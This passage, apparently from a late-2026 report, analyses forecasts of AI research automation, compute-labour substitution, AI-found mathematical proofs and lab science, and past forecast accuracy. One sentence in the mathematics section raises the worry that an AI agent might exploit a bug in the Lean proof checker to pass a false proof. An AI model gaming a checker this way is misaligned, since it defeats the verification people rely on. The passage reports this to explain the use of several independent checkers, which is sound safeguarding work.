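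Most of Kwa's values are educated guesses. In the model, software efficiency is growing fivefold a year in January 2026, and AI is doing between a quarter and a half of the tasks. The company's compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly. Its human staff doubles every year until 2029, then grows by 10% a year.

A rough calculation from such assumptions has the automated share reaching 99% in autumn 2031. At the growth rates of early 2026, effective compute rises 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). If the automated share starts at 37.5% and the speed of automation is average, both the middle of Kwa's ranges, effective compute must grow about two-million-fold to bring the share to 99%, which takes 5.7 years. The full model also includes the faster research that automation brings and the later slowdown in hiring and chip purchases, and its median is late 2032.

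The same calculation gives the end of 2028 at the fastest speed of automation in Kwa's range, and spring 2034 at the slowest. That range of speeds is mostly a guess about how much better AI has to get before it can do the next group of research tasks, which METR's trends don't measure directly.

Much of the growth in research output in this model comes from compute. With the middle values, going from 37.5% to 99% automation multiplies effective labour by about 62 but research output by only 2.4, the same effect as a little over a year of compute growth. Labour has a small exponent partly because many people working in parallel achieve less than a few people working faster.

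Kwa's model reaches an early date even though he deliberately ruled out faster-than-exponential growth from software alone, with compute fixed. In most of his simulations, research output rises between 300 and 3,000 times by 2035. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That seems too confident, because most of these models share the assumption that the numbers of chips and staff will keep growing fast for several more years.

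### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project divides the same process into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The project's model extends METR's time horizon to the length of task an automated coder would need to handle. It then adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff, for help from AI, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

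In the second stage, AI acquires the research taste of the best human researcher. Coding skill determines how quickly a company can set up experiments, while taste determines how much it learns from each one. The AI Futures Project notes that better coding helps less and less once chips for experiments run short. Better taste still helps, because a company with good taste wastes fewer experiments.

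The third stage goes from full automation of AI R&D to superintelligence. The fastest simulations usually depend on a *taste-only singularity*, in which AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of the research speedup then takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. In the December 2025 version, a taste-only singularity occurred in 38% of simulations. With the median settings, each doubling would have taken 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving.

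That version also moved the group's forecast for a *superhuman coder*, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. Including experiment compute added about one of those five years, and slower growth in chips and staff added another. Smaller gains from partly automated research, including the effect of diminishing returns, added two years, and new estimates for other parameters added the fifth.

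### Why the two models differ

Kwa's date is later than the AI Futures Project's current dates in 2027, but their different treatments of compute can't explain the gap. Kwa combines labour and compute in a Cobb–Douglas function, while the AI Futures Project treats them as slight complements, with ρ at about −0.15. By itself, Kwa's choice would produce the earlier date.

Three other assumptions push Kwa's date later. He assumes AI never takes over all of the work, leaves out research taste as a separate skill, and assumes capabilities grow no faster than exponentially. The last assumption may matter most. METR reports that changing the assumption about how much easier each successive doubling of the time horizon gets could move the AI Futures Model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

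Newer evidence probably explains more of the gap than any of these choices. When Kwa published his model, the AI Futures Model predicted that a superhuman coder would arrive less than a year before his date for 99% automation. The AI Futures Project has since updated its forecast to reflect rapid progress in 2026, while Kwa's date is still based on estimates from January.

### Can labour replace compute?

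Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute can replace labour by looking at what AI companies bought. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if compute can easily replace labour, companies should have bought much more compute per employee. They gathered estimates of wages, chip prices, staff and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and measured how strongly compute per employee responded to prices.

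They report an *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). A value of 1 is Cobb–Douglas, and anything lower means that the inputs are complements. Their main estimate was 2.58, so labour and compute would replace each other easily. With equal weights and compute fixed, ten times the labour would multiply output by 4.6, and adding more labour could raise output without limit.

Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments, those close to the size of the company's largest models, instead of raw compute. An experiment on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so researchers may need experiments at this scale. Each one gets more expensive as the largest models grow, even though chips get cheaper. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra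 labour is useless without more experiments.

The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of R&D compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

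Evidence about algorithms gives some support to the pessimistic version. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the advances that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Other researchers have estimated that better algorithms made the first stage of training 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. If these findings are right, a company that relied on small tests would miss many of the best ideas.

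A strongly negative ρ is also hard to reconcile with the industry's history. Compute per researcher at the leading companies has risen by orders of magnitude. If compute and researchers were strict complements, most of the extra compute would have been nearly useless until the companies hired more people.

### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the effort that produced it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) does this for several branches of AI, using the number of published papers to measure effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares those results with others and adds a new estimate based mainly on the cost of running models.

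| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and two co-authors) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Efficiency of AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

If compute for experiments never ran short, r would only have to exceed 1, and most central estimates do. But Ho and Whitfill think compute should have about two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. That raises the threshold to 3, which no central estimate reaches.

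Other forecasters give compute less weight. METR quotes a rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which overall research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour means how fast each researcher works. Under that rule, the threshold would be about 1.8, and the estimate for language models would be just above it. Whether AI could keep accelerating its own development on fixed compute therefore depends as much on the weight given to compute as on r.

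Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in these estimates, including their own. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the transformer's residual connections, which came largely from work on computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out universities, whose effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. Estimates of efficiency are usually averages over several years, which could hide a recent acceleration.

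They also doubt the equation itself. Jones wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but forecasters apply it to a sudden increase of several orders of magnitude. The equation has no hard limit on parallel work, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

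### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress that a single r combines. AI can become able to do more research tasks, or it can do the same tasks with less compute. Both kinds of progress have to be fast enough, because if AI only gets more efficient, the tasks humans still do eventually limit the pace of research, and if it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more work.

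Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew each input from its published range. Tadepalli cautions that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Slow efficiency gains were the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, and learning the true rate of those gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

The capability condition looks easier to meet, but that judgment depends on a bold assumption. Tadepalli infers the lengths of research tasks from the tasks in METR's tests, and so estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Real research may contain more very long tasks than those tests do, in which case each doubling would automate less, about 30% at the low end of Tadepalli's range.

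Tadepalli also leaves out the chips that experiments need. The compute in the model only runs automated researchers, so 49% is probably too high as an answer to whether compute would stop the loop.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI's improvement of itself is already self-sustaining. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research effort by at least 15%. They compare this with the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported after a gain of about 16 points, which is only 9% a point even if the staff weren't exaggerating.

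For the loop to sustain itself, research effort would have to double with every five points on the index, but it has been doubling with every eight at best. If Greenblatt's weights are right, the shortfall is larger, because four times the labour gives only 2.1 times the research effort, so effort rises by about 5% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, so the loop could still become self-sustaining soon.

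### Better judgement in place of chips

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them, so an AI with excellent research taste could partly make up for a shortage of chips. Until recently, agents were bad at choosing experiments. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents repeated eight research projects on much more powerful chips, and their average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), agents generally did worse when they could decide how to divide a compute budget among experiments. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents' gains typically levelled off after about nine hours, and they spent much of their remaining budget on retries and near-repeats.

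These results suggest that poor judgement, rather than a shortage of compute, limited agents on small projects in early 2026. They provide little evidence about a company whose researchers have plenty of good ideas but lack the compute to test them.

The best models now seem to have much better judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested 20 models on eight new research problems. Each model could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with 2.3 times less computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The experts, who came from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, had the same coding agent and budget of 40 chip-hours.

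If this carried over to a whole company, it would act like a larger supply of chips. In the example with ρ at −1, ten times the labour multiplied output by only 1.8. If better taste also made each experiment worth 2.3 of the original ones, output would be multiplied by 3.7, and the ceiling on output would rise from 2 to 4.6 times the starting level.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that this multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. When they put that trend into the AI Futures Model, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

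Eight problems are a small basis for that conclusion. Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to give quick, clear feedback, which is where AI usually does best, and the three-month trend covers less than a year. The models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. The multiplier measures how much sooner a model reaches a given score on one chip, not how many fewer chips it needs. Still, the test is better evidence about taste than the trends in other skills that the AI Futures Project previously used.

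### How fast compute is growing

All the thresholds for an explosion assume a fixed supply of chips, but the supply is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. METR said in July 2026 that compute was tripling every year.

Even without any help from AI, threefold annual growth in compute would raise research effort by a factor of 1.6 each year if compute's weight is 0.45, and by 2.1 if it is two-thirds. METR considers a case in which compute grows eightfold over two years while AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's rule, research effort then rises by a factor of 5.1, with AI contributing a factor of 2 and compute about 2.5.

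AI labour can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because companies can move chips from other uses to agents. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so it can't grow 100-fold again. Giving many more chips to agents will now leave noticeably fewer for experiments, unless OpenAI buys more.

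Growth in chips could slow for reasons unrelated to research. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Investors may also refuse to keep multiplying their spending. But more capable AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips. That loop is slower than improving software, but it could keep progress accelerating even if r is too low for software to do so alone.

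### What would decide the matter

METR's investigators saw no obvious bottleneck ahead at Anthropic, but a shortage of experiments might not appear until AI labour is far more abundant. AI companies could look for signs of a shortage now.

The easiest evidence to gather would be a breakdown of each company's research spending into staff, chips for experiments and chips for running agents. As AI makes research labour much cheaper, the share spent on experiments should rise if labour and experiments are complements, and fall if one can easily replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on spending on chips for running agents.

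Companies could also run the kind of experiment Ho and Whitfill want, with compute budgets assigned to teams at random. Taking away 99% of a team's chips would create the same ratio of labour to compute as giving it a hundred times the labour, and would be much cheaper. In the equal-weights example, a team with a hundredth of the chips would produce 10% as much under Cobb–Douglas, 6% with ρ at −0.2, and 2% with ρ at −1. The teams could consist of AI agents, so a company could afford hundreds of trials. It would then test the best discoveries on a large model, because an improvement that works only at small scale wouldn't count.

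Research results vary so much that even hundreds of trials might not distinguish 10% from 6%, but they should distinguish 10% from 2%. A company would also need to measure how much compute its newest methods save, as in the test of old and new training methods proposed for Anthropic. That measurement would give the rate of efficiency progress, which is the biggest unknown in Tadepalli's simulations.

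If teams with few chips produced about a tenth as much, and their discoveries worked at full scale, compute would slow automated researchers without capping what they could achieve. The early forecasts would then depend mainly on whether AI can do the research. If those teams produced almost nothing, AI might still take over every research job by 2028 or 2032, but progress after that would be little faster than the rate at which companies could add chips or learn to get more from each experiment.

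## Do gains in AI research carry over to other sciences?

Other sciences may not be automated at the same time as AI research. Some gains carry over at once because the same general models work in many fields. Google's Co-Scientist, for example, uses Gemini to propose hypotheses in biology, so its hypotheses should improve as Gemini does. But scientists also have to find out which hypotheses are right, and the time this takes varies widely.

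| Field | What checks a result | How long the check can take |
|---|---|---|
| Training small AI models | Running the code | Hours |
| Pure mathematics | A proof-checking program | About a day for an extremely long proof |
| Weather forecasting | The weather | Days |
| Cell biology | Living cells | Days to months |
| New medical treatments | Thousands of patients | 10–15 years |

Being able to check results quickly isn't enough for AI to succeed at research. AI experiments can be quick to run, but agents still struggle with open-ended AI research. By contrast, the famous mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 were precise questions, and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer.

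### Three results in mathematics

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language with a small program, called the kernel, that checks every step against fixed logical rules. If every step passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether a person or a machine found the proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since he was a student, and he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting.

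Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis descends from Stepanov's method, which proves a simpler version of the hypothesis. That method uses a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of the points being counted. A polynomial has a limited number of zeros, so there can't be too many such points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero many times over. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts" that carry functions from one group of symmetries to another. Alpöge's timeline for the work covers about six weeks.

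The proof is 17 million lines long, but outsiders confirmed it within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.
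4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

They had good reason to use several checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and some people wondered whether an agent might exploit a flaw in Lean instead of writing a real proof. He built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Claude wrote con-leche's kernel, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), so AI helped with both the proof and the checking, which would be worrying if con-leche had been the only checker.

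People check human-written proofs much more slowly. Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still working through it, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

The second result is about how many steps it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 it was down to about 2.371. Many researchers expected it to reach 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes two AI-generated proofs from OpenAI. The first, in October, showed that the exponent can be lowered to 9/4, or 2.25, and the second, in November, showed that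 it can't go lower. Ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 2.25 means that multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes a billion steps instead of a trillion. Maier doesn't expect the result to change practical computing, because it describes how the number of steps grows for extremely large matrices.

Mathematicians had been asking about this exponent for more than fifty years, so OpenAI and its model didn't have to come up with the question. People also added to the October result after its release. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that this kind of argument can't give an exponent below 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the proof for other specialists.

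OpenAI formalized the final result in Lean, but the formal version leaves out division, which the paper's theorem allows. The difference is small, since Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division usually doesn't affect the exponent. Even so, a person has to compare the theorem checked in Lean with the one stated in the paper. Formal checking is still valuable. In October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers, none of them formalized, because of a sign error.

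The third result, which Google DeepMind released on 2 December, is one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields. A field's *class group* measures how badly it fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups. The new proof shows that in "imaginary" quadratic fields, the average number of elements x of the class group for which 5x = 0 is exactly two, counting zero itself.

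A team of AI agents called Cogentic found the proof by splitting the equation in two. It paired each x with a second element y, so that 2x = y and 2y = −x. Together these give 4x = −x, so 5x = 0. Each of the two equations is about as manageable as the corresponding problem for 3x = 0, which Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn solved in 1971.

Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and Google DeepMind, guided the agents, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). But he learned the central idea from them. 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that Cogentic first showed that the average was bounded, and the research team then pushed it to find the exact value. Pagano understood how the proof worked only after the agents had finished. He extended the method to every odd prime and gave it back to the agents,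 which used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and several new results. Cogentic also translated the main theorems into Lean and checked them.

People had posed all three problems decades earlier, and other AI results of 2026 also started from human suggestions. A mathematician at the University of Chicago suggested the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude disproved in July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids using an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. AI sometimes finds results that nobody asked for. In August, Anthropic described a new theorem about Riemann's zeta function that Claude had found by accident during an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Finding such a theorem is still much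 less than proposing a problem that occupies other mathematicians for decades.

### Is a proof enough?

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticized AI companies for treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but called this only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Mathematicians value a problem like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect to need new ideas to solve it.

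The Riemann proof, which came two months later, illustrates their concern. Alpöge says he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. A version in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists, arguing in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something people can't understand isn't a proof at all.

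One reply is that understanding can come later. Pagano drew a general method from a proof he hadn't devised. Human experts have also worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and a mathematician quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) called its implications "staggering". Alpöge expects people to greatly simplify his proof too.

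This is a good reply to the claim that AI proofs are worthless, but even on this view, people may understand results much more slowly than AI produces them. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind calls this "proof indigestion". The delay would hold back mathematics less if AI could build on its own work without waiting for people. Cogentic already does this on a small scale by recording the intermediate results that pass its review so that later attempts can use them.

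Outside mathematics, people often need a reliable answer more than an explanation. Doctors used anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, but they did need to know that the drugs worked, and a proof checker could not have established that.

### Co-Scientist in the laboratory

Google published its research on Co-Scientist in *Nature* in May 2026. The system uses a team of agents to propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. According to *A New Era of Discovery* (Matias, 2026), scientists have used it in research on antimicrobial resistance, plant immunity and liver fibrosis.

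The work on antimicrobial resistance was a rediscovery. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance. In 2024, before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it suggested five explanations. The one it ranked first matched his team's answer, that the superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says that this idea would have saved the team years.

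That may be true, but people had chosen the question and done the experiments. Penadés also knew the answer when he described the problem, so he may have included details pointing towards it that a scientist starting the project might not have known to include.

In the liver fibrosis study, Co-Scientist made predictions that nobody had tested. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat this scarring of the liver. He picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. People still chose the disease and supplied the cells and tests.

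Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist is better than Peltz at choosing them. If two of the five were bound to work and Co-Scientist had picked its three at random, it would have picked both 30% of the time. Also, drugs that work on cells often fail in patients. The drug test is still stronger evidence than the rediscovery, because nobody knew the answer beforehand. For plant immunity, Matias doesn't describe how people and the AI divided the work.

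AI can test many more of its ideas when the data already exist. Google's Empirical Research Assistance writes thousands of versions of a scientific program and keeps the ones that score best. Researchers have used it to predict seasonal water runoff in California and hospital admissions for respiratory illness. Weather forecasters get even better feedback, since they learn within days whether a forecast was right. In October 2025, Google's weather model predicted five days ahead that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly and hit Jamaica.

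Scores on science tests are weaker evidence about laboratory work. Google DeepMind says that leading models now outperform human experts on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, but the people who wrote the questions already knew the answers. First Proof, a challenge held in February, came closer to research because it used ten unpublished problems from mathematicians' own work. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia had the best result, solving six of them within the week allowed. Neither test measures the ability to judge whether a surprising measurement is a discovery or comes from a contaminated sample, which a biologist also has to do.

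### What thinking faster can't shorten

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* argues that AI has made ideas abundant while testing them remains slow and costly, and that the gap between producing ideas and testing them is widening in most disciplines. Suppose a biologist spends two weeks planning an experiment and ten weeks running it. An AI that planned it instantly would cut the cycle from twelve weeks to ten, making the research only 1.2 times as fast.

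Some of those ten weeks are unavoidable because cells need time to grow and chemical reactions take time to finish. Physicists may have to wait years for engineers to build a new telescope or particle accelerator. AI might improve the design or the building schedule, but physicists would still have to wait for the instrument to be built before using it.

Clinical trials need patients as well as time. Suppose 10% of patients on the usual treatment have a heart attack within a year, and a new drug lowers this to 8%. Researchers would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI found a drug that lowered the rate to 5%, about 430 in each group would be enough. The trial would be much cheaper and researchers could recruit the patients sooner, but doctors would still have to follow each patient for a year.

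Better choices about what to test can save far more time than faster planning. If one in ten candidate drugs works, a laboratory testing them one at a time will need ten tests on average to find a success. If AI chooses better candidates, so that four in ten work, the average falls to 2.5. Research taste plays this role in AI research, and Peltz's study is a small test of it in medicine.

AI can also replace some experiments with simulations. If ten of 1,000 possible drugs work, a simulation that correctly identifies eight of them but wrongly passes 5% of the others leaves about 58 to test in the laboratory. The researchers miss two drugs that work but avoid more than 900 tests.

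Researchers can rely on a simulation's estimated error rates only if they have compared the simulation with real experiments. Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, AlphaFold, is useful partly because it gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so researchers know when to use another method. In a new field with little data, scientists may have to do many of the slow experiments before they can build a good simulation.

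Automated laboratories are another way to test more ideas. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are all investing in them, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network. Robots can work all night and run many independent experiments side by side, but adding more robots doesn't speed up a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last. These laboratories are also expensive, suit only some fields and are at an early stage.

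Experimenters also rely on know-how that they rarely write down, such as how to get a difficult cell line to grow. Scientists have begun to put some of this know-how into instruction files for AI agents. This may work well for routine methods, but an agent can't feel that a sample is too sticky or notice an odd smell unless it has the right sensors.

For these reasons, full automation of AI R&D in 2028 would not mean that biology was automated that year. Biologists would probably get much better hypotheses, analysis and experimental designs soon afterwards. How much faster they made discoveries would depend on how many experiments those designs made unnecessary and how many laboratories could run the rest.

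### A fair contest in biology

An independent institute could test whether AI matches scientists in an experimental field by holding a contest in cell biology. Agents and human teams would need equal budgets, blind judging and an independent team to repeat the successful experiments, as in a fair test of AI research. Each side would choose its own questions within the field and write down its predictions before testing them. The same technicians would carry out both sides' instructions without knowing which side wrote them. The agents would have to interpret the results and choose the next experiment without human help.

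Before the experiments began, experts would rate how surprising and important each prediction would be if true. If the institute only counted correct predictions, a team could win by predicting the obvious.

If about 30% of the human teams' predictions held up, the institute would need about 260 predictions from each side to show with reasonable confidence that the agents' success rate was no more than ten percentage points lower. The agents would also have to do about as well as the human teams on the predictions experts had rated most important. Many tests on cells take only a few weeks and can run side by side, so a well-funded institute might finish in a year or two. A similar contest over new medical treatments would last more than a decade, so AI could match medical researchers long before anyone could prove it.

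## How past forecasts have fared, and what experts now expect

It is too early to score forecasts of when AI will automate research, but we can now check forecasters' predictions about 2025 and 2026. Predictions for 2026 mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Predictions about AI's effects on the world have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

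In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

She had changed her mind because of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its measured time horizon. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. She no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

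On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She also suspected that time horizons might stop being meaningful for longer tasks. It is almost impossible to split an hour of debugging among several people, but a month-long project usually consists of smaller jobs. AI that can consistently do 80-hour jobs might therefore make progress on a project of any size, with some agents dividing up the work for others. Cotra doubted this would work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

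METR's November estimate was about 40 hours, at the top of the range Cotra had thought likely in January. At the growth rate METR reported, the horizon would be about 50 hours by the end of December. Her January forecast was therefore too low but not badly wrong, and her correction in March now looks too high. How accurate her forecasts turn out to be may depend on which tasks count, since Kinniment and colleagues changed the task set in November and warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

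### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI reaches superhuman levels during 2027. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In December 2025, the group's updated model put full coding automation about three years later than its previous model had.

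AI also progressed less in 2025 than other forecasters had thought it might. ryan_greenblatt had thought it plausible that the 50% horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded from tests of new models that the time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change rests on his judgement rather than a measurement, and at his new doubling time of four months it brings his date forward by about six months.

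In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding. In the simplest version of the coding method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus one) was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder would arrive when coding was 20 times as fast. The gain would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

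All three methods gave similar dates, which the researchers found encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted that they might have favoured their existing views without realizing it.

In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates again after METR's report on Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They say that even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November.

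When a model gives a result such a low probability, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. If METR was five times as likely to report a speedup this large when it was real as when it wasn't, the chance that the speedup is real would rise from the model's 4% to only about 17%. That is probably too low, since the surprise is also a reason to distrust the model. But the model's new median of February 2027 assumes METR's rough estimate is correct, so it is less certain than it looks.

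Mowshowitz criticizes forecasters for reacting so strongly to the report. He thinks many of them were only catching up with evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI had published months earlier.

### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, gives a way to check the prediction. It would be clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do any of the following:

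- all or virtually all of AI R&D;
- virtually all the remote work in scientific research at a typical company or laboratory, in most relevant fields;
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Redwood Research thought powerful AI had about a 6% chance of arriving by the date Anthropic predicted. Anthropic had never given a probability for its prediction, so Redwood Research assumed that it meant about 50%. On that assumption, a missed date would be only modest evidence against Anthropic's judgement.

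Redwood Research also worked out which milestones would have to be reached along the way, by compressing the *AI 2027* scenario into less time. Anthropic never endorsed these milestones.

| Date | Speed of research engineers with AI | Engineering tasks on which AI usually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day of human work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
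| December 2026 | Not stated | Virtually all research engineering |

Anthropic is ahead of this schedule on engineers' speed and behind it on task length. In a March poll, its research staff estimated that AI had increased their output fourfold, though the poll measured output rather than engineers' speed. For task length, Redwood Research suggests halving METR's time horizon, since work inside a company is harder than a benchmark. METR's November figure of 40 hours then becomes 20, a length the schedule set for April. Models that the companies haven't released may be further along.

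Redwood Research's own expectations were also too cautious. It predicted that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering about twice as fast and usually succeed at tasks that take a company's engineers a full day. Both had probably happened by November 2026. It may still be right about powerful AI, even though it underestimated these earlier steps.

### Test scores and effects in the world

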